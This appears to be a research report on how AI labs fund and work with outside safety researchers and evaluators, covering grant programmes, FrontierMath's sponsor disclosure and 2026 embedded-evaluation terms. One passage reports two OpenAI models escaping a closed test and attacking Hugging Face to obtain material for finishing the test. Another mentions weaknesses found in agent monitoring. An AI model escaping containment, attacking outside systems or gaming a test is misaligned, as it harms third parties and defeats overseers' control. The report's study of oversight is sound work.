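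*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), by a group from Carnegie Mellon and several other institutions, acknowledges a second award. The group asked whether people could supervise a model only on easy problems and still get good answers to hard ones. They tested this on competition mathematics problems, which are sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained one model to judge solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used it to guide another model on problems from all five levels.

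The approach worked fairly well. After training against the judge, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) correctly answered 34.0% of a 500-problem test. The best model of that size that the group had only fine-tuned on example solutions from all five levels scored 31.4% with one attempt per problem. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when the judge helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. A model of the same size, trained only on easy problems, scored at most 46.0% using a majority vote among 256 attempts and no judge. These scores are very low by the standards of late 2026, but the experiment was meant to compare methods.

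But OpenAI can't take much credit for this result. Sun and colleagues released the first version in March 2024, a month before the date TTIC gives for the awards, and they also thanked Microsoft for support. The grant may have paid for revisions or for the recipient's next project, but the main experiments must have been nearly complete by the time any money arrived.

Much of the work behind Harvard's *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* was probably also done before the grant, since the paper appeared in June 2024, only about two months after the awards. The researchers built a display that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them. They trained simple classifiers to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of an open-weight model. The classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time on artificial conversations,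 but the gender classifier's accuracy fell to 85% on real Reddit comments. One author credited both the Superalignment Fast Grants and Harvard's Kempner Institute.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also sponsored the Harvard group. It recommended $1 million over two years for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. The award dates from January 2024, before OpenAI chose its grantees, and covered the same subject as OpenAI's grant, the models of users that chatbots build. It would have lasted until about the beginning of 2026, so the group would have had time to replace OpenAI's support if it had ended.

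The fourth award supported one of the many contributors to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (July 2024), who also had funding from Stanford Data Science. The paper surveys technical questions relevant to regulating AI, which is a fairly different subject from weak-to-strong generalization. The grantee was evidently free to work on other topics, a mildly encouraging sign for independence.

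All four therefore published work that credits OpenAI, and all had at least one other source of support available. But Li and Arora's paper is the only clear case of a project that went from an award to a result published well after the team was dissolved. The sample also favours success, because a researcher who lost a grant and abandoned a project would have no paper in which to mention it. The 46 awards not traced here could include some bad experiences, or just as easily dozens of uneventful ones.

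### How many contacts left OpenAI

The grants announcement lists 18 contributors. At least six had left OpenAI by the middle of May 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Chris Clark. Kahn confirms the first two departures. Commenters on the forum post about the resignations reported the other four, and one quoted a company spokesperson confirming that Clark had left. This count stops in mid-May, so the total by the end of 2024 may be higher.

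The departures made up a third of the list, but they included some of its more important people. When Aschenbrenner announced the grants, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen", so he was probably the programme's main champion inside the company. He and both leaders of the team were gone within about a month of the awards. Clark had been OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, so the company also lost a senior person from outside the research staff.

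According to one of the commenters, four of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors had left by then, which is the same proportion as in the other count. The 12 would have been the most natural readers of Li and Arora's work. Most still worked at OpenAI, so the company had not lost all its expertise, but they no longer belonged to a team dedicated to solving this problem.

Leike joined Anthropic later in May, and Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence in June. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who was expected to take over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. Grantees who knew Leike or Schulman personally could still have asked them for advice, and might have gained a contact at a second possible sponsor. The departures did much more harm to grantees who knew them only through OpenAI's Slack workspace. It is unclear whether the planned office hours ever took place.

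### Honouring the awards and continuing the programme

OpenAI seems to have honoured its awards. There are no known reports of a cancelled grant, and Li and Arora's acknowledgement suggests that the company paid. This doesn't prove that all 50 recipients got their money, because people may keep quiet about a late or missing payment if they hope for another grant or a job at OpenAI.

How much credit OpenAI deserves also depends on when it paid. Instalments would be better evidence of good faith than a single payment at the start, because somebody in the company would have had to keep approving them after the programme's champions had left. Either way, the grantees had a firmer promise in one respect than the Superalignment team, because their grants were for an agreed sum over an agreed period. The team's 20% compute allocation had no formula and could be cut at each quarterly budget review.

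OpenAI appears never to have held a second round of Superalignment Fast Grants, and there is no sign that it renewed the student fellowship, despite its stated hope of doing so. A student who started in the spring of 2024 would have used up the money by the spring of 2025. OpenAI's next fellowship for outside safety researchers began about 17 months later, in September 2026, which was too long for someone in the middle of a doctorate to wait. It lasts less than half as long as the student fellowship did.

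Recipients of two-year project grants had longer to prepare, since their money could have lasted until about the spring of 2026, but they too would have needed another funder for the next stage. Arora had some protection from public grants, and the Harvard group had support from Open Philanthropy. Newcomers were the most likely to struggle. OpenAI had deliberately encouraged them by requiring no experience of alignment research. They had changed fields partly because a leading lab told them the problem was urgent, and the lab dissolved its own team within weeks.

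### Later reorganizations and the return to outside funding

OpenAI continued to rearrange its safety staff. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI has described such changes as routine reorganizations.

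This explanation is plausible for any one of the changes. Fast-growing companies often move people around, and researchers can do good safety work inside a larger group. It is less convincing for all three together, because each team existed only briefly or closed when its leader left. The turnover matters more to an outside researcher than the reason for it. A two-year grant awarded in the spring of 2024 would have outlasted Superalignment and AGI Readiness and ended within a few months of Mission Alignment's closure. A grantee who wanted a steady contact would have done better to rely on a particular researcher than on a team.

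OpenAI nevertheless began funding outside research again in 2026. It donated $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February, the same month it closed its own Mission Alignment team, and followed with its Safety Fellowship in April. If the forum commenter is right about Schmidt's share of the Fast Grants, the donation was larger than OpenAI's own contribution to those grants.

The new funding did not restore the old programme. OpenAI describes the fellowship as "a new program" and has not promised to return to the 2024 grantees or their questions. However, its case for the donation is close to what the Superalignment team argued in 2023, and rather far from the emphasis on testing in Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike.

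Company statements are an unreliable guide to priorities. The Next Web's report on the fellowship recounts that when New Yorker journalists asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." One careless answer doesn't outweigh a $7.5 million donation, but an applicant might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI will prioritize alignment research in its next budget.

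### What might have happened if the team had survived

The timing makes it quite likely that the dissolution is why there was no second round, but OpenAI might not have held one anyway. It had never promised a second round, only hoped to continue the student fellowship, and many companies run a grant competition once and then lose interest. Schmidt might have declined to pay again. Even if the team had survived, it would have been short of computing power and might have preferred to spend any spare money on its own experiments.

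People who watched the resignations disagreed about why the team had existed. One commenter on the forum post called Superalignment "safety-washing", meaning a way to look responsible without changing course. If so, the grants would probably have lapsed once the publicity faded, whoever was in charge. Another commenter believed that OpenAI had rival factions, and that one of them truly wanted the research but lost power after the November board fight. If that is right, a different outcome in November might have led to several more rounds of grants. The record of the grants fits both explanations, since a company might pay its existing grantees because it believed in the research or because it wanted to avoid a scandal.

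It is also hard to say how much the loss of contacts hurt the research. Regular advice from OpenAI might have helped Li and Arora publish their paper sooner, or it might have steered them towards something more practical and less interesting. Li and Arora were unusually strong researchers, chosen from 2,700 applicants, and may have produced the same theorem without any grant.

Researchers could ask all 50 recipients when their last payment arrived, whether anyone at OpenAI answered their quarterly emails, and who paid for their next year of work. Applicants who narrowly missed an award could serve as a comparison group, as at the Alignment Project. Data from these two groups could not show what the team would have done had it survived, because every Fast Grants recipient lost it in the same month.

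## Whether the sponsor used the work: interviews and follow-up on the Democratic Inputs grants

Nobody appears to have interviewed the Superalignment grantees, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI used their results. The evidence is better for an earlier OpenAI programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, because two outside scholars spoke to some of its grantees and OpenAI has published several accounts of its later work on the same subject.

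The programme was about who should decide how a model behaves when people disagree, a part of alignment that has no purely technical answer. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide. The suggested questions included when an assistant should give medical advice and whether it should offer emotional support.

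Each team had to try its process on at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20, 2023, and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by July 14, which left them about 14 weeks. The company warned that the results would not bind it, at least for now, and wrote that participants' answers mattered less than improvements in the process. A fair test of uptake is therefore whether OpenAI used the methods, rather than whether it adopted the answers.

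OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications for the grants. When it closed the programme in January 2024, it announced a new Collective Alignment team to build on the programme's ideas. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the team would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in the company's models. It would also keep working with the grantees and run pilots that used their prototypes to steer the models.

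### Three of the funded methods

A team at Remesh, a company that runs large online discussions, wrote a policy for an AI assistant using what it called collective dialogues. Participants answer questions in their own words, then vote on one another's answers. An AI model turns the well-supported answers into draft clauses, experts edit the draft, and the public votes on the result.

The team looked for clauses with support across groups that usually disagree. One way to measure this is to score each clause by its lowest support in any group. A clause liked by 90% of younger people and 40% of older people scores 40%, however many young people took part. OpenAI reported that every guideline from the American participants, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The team also found a small group in every session who strongly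 objected to any restriction on what an assistant may answer, and the majority always outvoted them.

The Meaning Alignment Institute tried to identify the values behind people's opinions. Its chatbot presented a difficult case, such as a girl from a religious family who is considering an abortion, and asked what an AI assistant should do. It then kept asking why, and summarized each person's reasons on a "value card". Participants compared the cards, and the institute combined their comparisons into a "moral graph", a map of how the values relate. In April 2024, the institute was trying to fine-tune a model on its graph, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk by the new team and one of the grantees.

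A University of Washington group started from examples instead of principles. A principle such as "consider both sides" of a political question is little help when a Canadian user asks about four parties. The group collected 33 starting cases on legal advice from an online forum and legal case studies, then showed 20 legal experts a range of chatbot answers and asked what made an answer appropriate. The experts named considerations such as the user's location, which the group used to generate many variations of each case. Other people could then judge a model's answers to these variations, and a developer could use the judgements to test a policy or train a model.

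OpenAI could therefore have adopted a way of writing policies, a new kind of training data or a library of test cases. All three were prototypes, but because of the open-source licence, neither cost nor ownership prevented OpenAI from using them.

### How far the sponsor shaped the projects

For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, Moats and Ganguly interviewed five people from four of the ten teams, for half an hour to an hour each, and exchanged emails with two more teams. They also compared OpenAI's call for proposals with all ten reports to look for shared assumptions. They found six, though at least one team departed from most of them.

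| Assumption | Basis in OpenAI's call | A project that did something different |
|---|---|---|
| The process must work at a large scale | Explicit: at least 500 people, preferably online | Common Ground held video discussions among three or four people, though it ran many of them |
| The public is guiding one general model | Implied by a sample question about personalization | Ubuntu-AI designed a separate image generator with African artists |
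| One procedure suits every group and topic | Not stated | Inclusive AI compared voting methods among disabled Americans and people in the Global South |
| The output should be abstract principles | Suggested by a comparison with laws | The University of Washington group collected cases |
| People should reach a consensus | A footnote treats more consensus as one possible sign of success | Recursive Public mapped the range of opinions |
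| Participants should represent the whole population | Explicit in the definition of a democratic process | Inclusive AI sought out neglected groups |

OpenAI's influence was strongest on scale and representation, which the call mentioned directly, though another footnote allowed teams to include extra members of a minority particularly affected by a question. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do, so the company also had some influence over the form of the results.

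The teams' tools explain much of the remaining similarity between the projects. Most teams built on something like Polis, a website designed to find agreement by having people submit short statements and vote on them. Many also had in mind Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. A researcher using both would probably look for principles that most people accept, whoever funded the work. OpenAI's choice of winners may also have made the projects look alike. It had far more than ten qualified applicants and says it wanted a variety of approaches, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the winners with the proposals it rejected.

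Moats and Ganguly tried a more open-ended approach with a few teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. They expected the teachers to object to quiz questions with Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind. One worried instead that ChatGPT would write similar quizzes for schools across the country and students would learn to predict them. The exercise was very small, but it revealed a practical problem that a vote on principles could easily have missed.

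By every account Moats and Ganguly heard, OpenAI did not try to steer the projects once it had awarded the money, and most teams were happy with the experience. That is good evidence that the teams worked independently during the grant, although the call for proposals had already limited the subject. Many teams also felt that OpenAI was not very interested in the final results, and some suspected that it already had its own plan. These are impressions, and the sample leaves out four teams, but the interviewees were anonymous by default and so had less reason to flatter a possible future sponsor.

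### What reached OpenAI's rules

The Collective Alignment team initially promised more than those impressions suggest. In the April 2024 talk, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said that the team was "incorporating a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment. He also described asking OpenAI's product and policy teams which of them could use public input.

The next month, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and was a natural place to use the grant research. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the draft as complementing the collective alignment work. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that early insights "directly informed some modifications"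 to the new version, but it does not identify them.

OpenAI gave a much fuller account that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). The company showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries up to 20 prompts each, with four possible answers per prompt. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about politics, sexual content, and conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

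OpenAI's researchers, and separately an AI model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. It postponed allowing erotica for adults.

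So public input did reach OpenAI's published rules, but it is much less clear that any grantee's method did. OpenAI does not credit one in its account of the 2025 study. Asking people to judge answers to specific prompts is similar to the University of Washington group's use of cases, but labs were training models on human rankings of answers before the grants began. The study also lacked several features the grantees had developed. Participants did not discuss the prompts with one another, and OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked them to approve the final changes. OpenAI's 2023 call defined a democratic process as requiring an exchange of opinions and a transparent group decision, so the study did not meet that definition. Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX used the term "market research" for public exercises that bind nobody.

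OpenAI used the same participants' answers again in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for what a good answer should do or avoid. When the criteria favoured one of two new answers, people preferred the same one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its aim of finding out why people prefer an answer is close to the Meaning Alignment Institute's, but again there is no acknowledged link. Hitzig and colleagues see the data mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, so it is not evidence that OpenAI trained a released model on these values.

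OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) is the most recent sign of the work. It says that the company is still investing in collective alignment and that "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" have contributed to changes in the rules. The document does not mention a team. The Collective Alignment team may still exist, or its members may now do similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. The Mission Alignment team that OpenAI disbanded early in 2026 was a different group.

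### What the grantees did next

Some grantees kept working with one another after the programme. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) brought together members of the Remesh and University of Washington teams. Aviv Ovadya, who had advised OpenAI on the grants, later founded the nonprofit AI & Democracy Foundation.

They divided the work between the public and experts. About 600 Americans helped choose the outcomes a chatbot should aim for when someone asks about mental health, such as helping a person in crisis avoid acting impulsively. Seven mental health experts then helped write rules that they expected to produce those outcomes. Support for each set of objectives was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from the earlier Remesh process. Support was higher partly because the new question was easier. Almost everyone wants a person in crisis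 to be safe, and people mostly disagree about how a chatbot should help.

Another AI model rates how well a chatbot's answer follows each rule, from −1 to 1. The answer's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the experts thought each rule would help achieve the objectives. For example, an answer that fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and completely breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Across 65 answers, these scores closely matched experts' own judgements, with a correlation of 0.84. That is promising, but 65 is a small number, and the public participants were considerably more optimistic about AI than Americans in general.

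Nobody who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI, but they and OpenAI probably exchanged some ideas. Moats and Ganguly understood that OpenAI had involved members of both teams in its later work. Seven months before the paper appeared, Lee had described almost the same division, with the public choosing the outcomes and experts deciding how a model should achieve them. The idea could have passed in either direction, and a list of credits would not show that.

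Other teams found uses outside the AI labs. Moats and Ganguly report that Common Ground (now Dembrane) and the Meaning Alignment Institute began applying their methods to subjects unrelated to AI. Remesh already had the United Nations and large companies as clients, so it never depended on OpenAI for an audience. In the 2024 talk, Ovadya mentioned a new call for similar tools, partly inspired by OpenAI's programme, with about $200,000 to award, a fifth of what OpenAI spent on its ten grants. It is mostly unclear who paid for the teams' later work, so their survival is better evidence that the ideas were useful than that replacement funding was easy to find.

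### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic used public input more directly. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also partnered with OpenAI, to train a model on principles from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults use a modified version of Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

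Participants fell into two groups with different opinions, based on their votes. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two estimates. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accepted would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers reworded the statements that passed as instructions and trained one model on them. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's standard constitution, the list of principles the company used for Claude.

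The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so they could not prove that any particular statement caused the improvement.

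When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to their constitution, and credited this research. One principle is a small result from a thousand people's suggestions, and it is unclear how much it changed Claude's behaviour. But Anthropic publicly linked the change to a specific finding, and OpenAI's public record contains no such link for any of its ten grants.

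### Why some ideas are easier to adopt

Anthropic's collaborators made their results easy to use by working within the company's existing system. Huang and colleagues put every statement into the form that Anthropic's training already used, and matched the number of ideas in the standard constitution. They removed suggestions that a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This made a working model possible, but participants could only change what Anthropic's method could accommodate.

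The Model Spec puts similar limits on public input at OpenAI. Clarifying an existing rule takes only a new sentence, but OpenAI says in its 2025 account that it is less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules. Ubuntu-AI's proposal would have been harder still to adopt, because it involved tracing generated images back to the artists whose work had trained the model and paying them, which no edit to the Model Spec could have done.

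A lab also uses outside research only if someone inside it wants the results. Tyna Eloundou and Sandhini Agarwal helped write OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals and were still working on collective alignment in the 2026 study. The work continued through Sam Altman's brief firing, which interrupted the grant programme, and the departure of Chris Clark, whom OpenAI had thanked for his help. Thomas Liao, who co-wrote the paper on the Anthropic experiment, had also left by the time it came out, but both companies still had other people who knew the work.

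These cases therefore can't show whether uptake ends when a lab loses everyone responsible for it. They do suggest that a programme can survive losing one supporter, whereas the Superalignment grants lost all their main supporters and never had a second round. But the comparison covers very few programmes, and public input may have been more useful to OpenAI's products than theories about superhuman AI.

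Keeping an internal owner also did not guarantee that OpenAI would use the grantees' own methods. Lee said that working with the teams helped OpenAI "get the ball rolling much more quickly" than it could have alone. Once its staff had learned enough, they could design their own studies, and a grantee might then have influenced the company but have nothing to cite in a grant application.

OpenAI could also have brought the grantees' knowledge in-house by hiring them. But it advertised for research engineers when it set up the team, and the six people it credits as main contributors to the 2025 and 2026 studies do not appear to have come from the grant projects. Expertise also moved from OpenAI to the grantees. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on OpenAI's early alignment research and whom OpenAI thanked for his help with the programme, coauthored the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2024 paper on human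 values.

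## Disputes over access and publication when outsiders work with a lab

By most accounts, OpenAI left the Democratic Inputs teams alone once it awarded the money. A lab has more at stake when outsiders measure its models, and may want to control what they see and publish. One of the best-documented disputes concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built with OpenAI's money. FrontierMath measures ability rather than alignment, but an alignment test could easily lead to a similar dispute.

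### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, in a paper that did not mention OpenAI. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper. For about six weeks, readers could not have known that one of the companies competing on the test had paid for it.

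Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six major contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that a lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

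OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch clarified later that month that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was setting aside 50 whose solutions it would keep to itself. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and may well have kept its word, but outsiders couldn't check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

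In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. This version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had updated the set of problems, so the gap between the two scores isn't evidence of cheating. But anyone who had relied on the December figure would have expected too much of the product.

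Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would see their work and what it was for. When it recruited mathematicians for a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, it named OpenAI as the sponsor and withheld 20 of the problems from the company. Epoch kept its sponsor on better terms, which made its scores easier to trust. It might not have got those terms so soon if the contractor had not complained in public.

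### OpenAI's pause and the promise of access

In 2026, outside evaluators wanted to see inside the labs, whereas with FrontierMath a lab had wanted to see a test that outsiders held. An accident in July improved the evaluators' chances. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from a closed test and reached the open internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in search of material that would help them complete the test.

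On August 18, OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. These changes moved its priorities in the opposite direction from the end of the Superalignment team, although OpenAI described the slowdown as temporary.

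The attack also strengthened the case for giving outsiders access earlier. METR had published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 (METR, *Updates*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught an incident like this one, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted labs to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-level access.

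In September, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) places Altman's promise after public alarm about the attack and after Anthropic's announcement. If alarm and competition prompted the promise, OpenAI will have less reason to keep it once the alarm fades or Anthropic loses interest.

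### The October dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

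The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

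Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets needs rules about how staff share them, and Korbak could have broken one while doing his job in good faith. OpenAI could also have enforced a reasonable rule more harshly because it disliked what the researchers were saying. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to decide.

The dismissals could harm outside research whichever account is right. Evaluators often learn where to look when an employee mentions a problem, and employees may now hesitate to do so. But there is no sign that METR lost its access. On October 22, less than two weeks after the announcement, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI agreed to further work with METR in November.

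### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require certain narrow redactions.

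A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. OpenAI gave each assessor a defined task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project.

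| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, records and systems for each agreed task |
| Contact with staff | Embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without prior approval |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
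| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
| Explaining redactions | METR can disclose them and say whether its findings depended on the missing material | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms look more generous, mainly because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow up on an unexpected finding without asking for new permission. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

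*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report on the new period, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is a respectable reason that many safety researchers would share. But the word "narrow" is less reassuring when redactions with a narrow purpose can cover so much of the evidence.

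METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. If METR had no comparable right then to describe what was missing, the new arrangement is an improvement.

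METR also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. This finding is awkward for Anthropic, so it is good evidence that the absence of a veto matters in practice.

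OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff are harder to defend. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence it could otherwise control least.

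*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would also give labs time to respond and fix problems before a report is published. This is common practice when researchers find a security flaw, since publishing it immediately could help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that a model was deceptive in training, unless the details would also help someone misuse the model. Apollo's terms at least rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

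Transluce can take disputes from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so some people with authority over OpenAI will see the findings on internal-only models, even though the public won't.

### Criticism of OpenAI's pilot

NPR spoke to researchers who thought OpenAI had promised much more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees properly. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

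Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not already on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act. Under the plan he quotes for METR, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). METR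 can't choose a different run, but it can set its own priorities within this one.

Goodfire's role is further from an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could be very useful, and OpenAI may be more likely to act on a problem Goodfire finds during training than on one it reads about in a report months later.

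Apollo's position shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has. A lab can offer less than the evaluator thinks necessary and still expect it to agree. In late September, Apollo argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. Seven weeks later, it accepted a more limited arrangement, which it called a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Accepting was probably sensible, because Apollo could hardly have studied OpenAI's training from outside.

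### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can at least avoid depending on the same lab for its salaries. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to walk away from a bad agreement without laying anyone off.

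However, METR accepts substantial free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a lab withdrew this access, METR might be able to pay for public models with donations, but not for unreleased ones. Its funding policy therefore protects the organization better than it protects any particular evaluation.

Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and supplying devices and office space. A comparable public policy from Apollo is harder to find. Apollo has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to, but that is much less direct than a payment from a company it is assessing.

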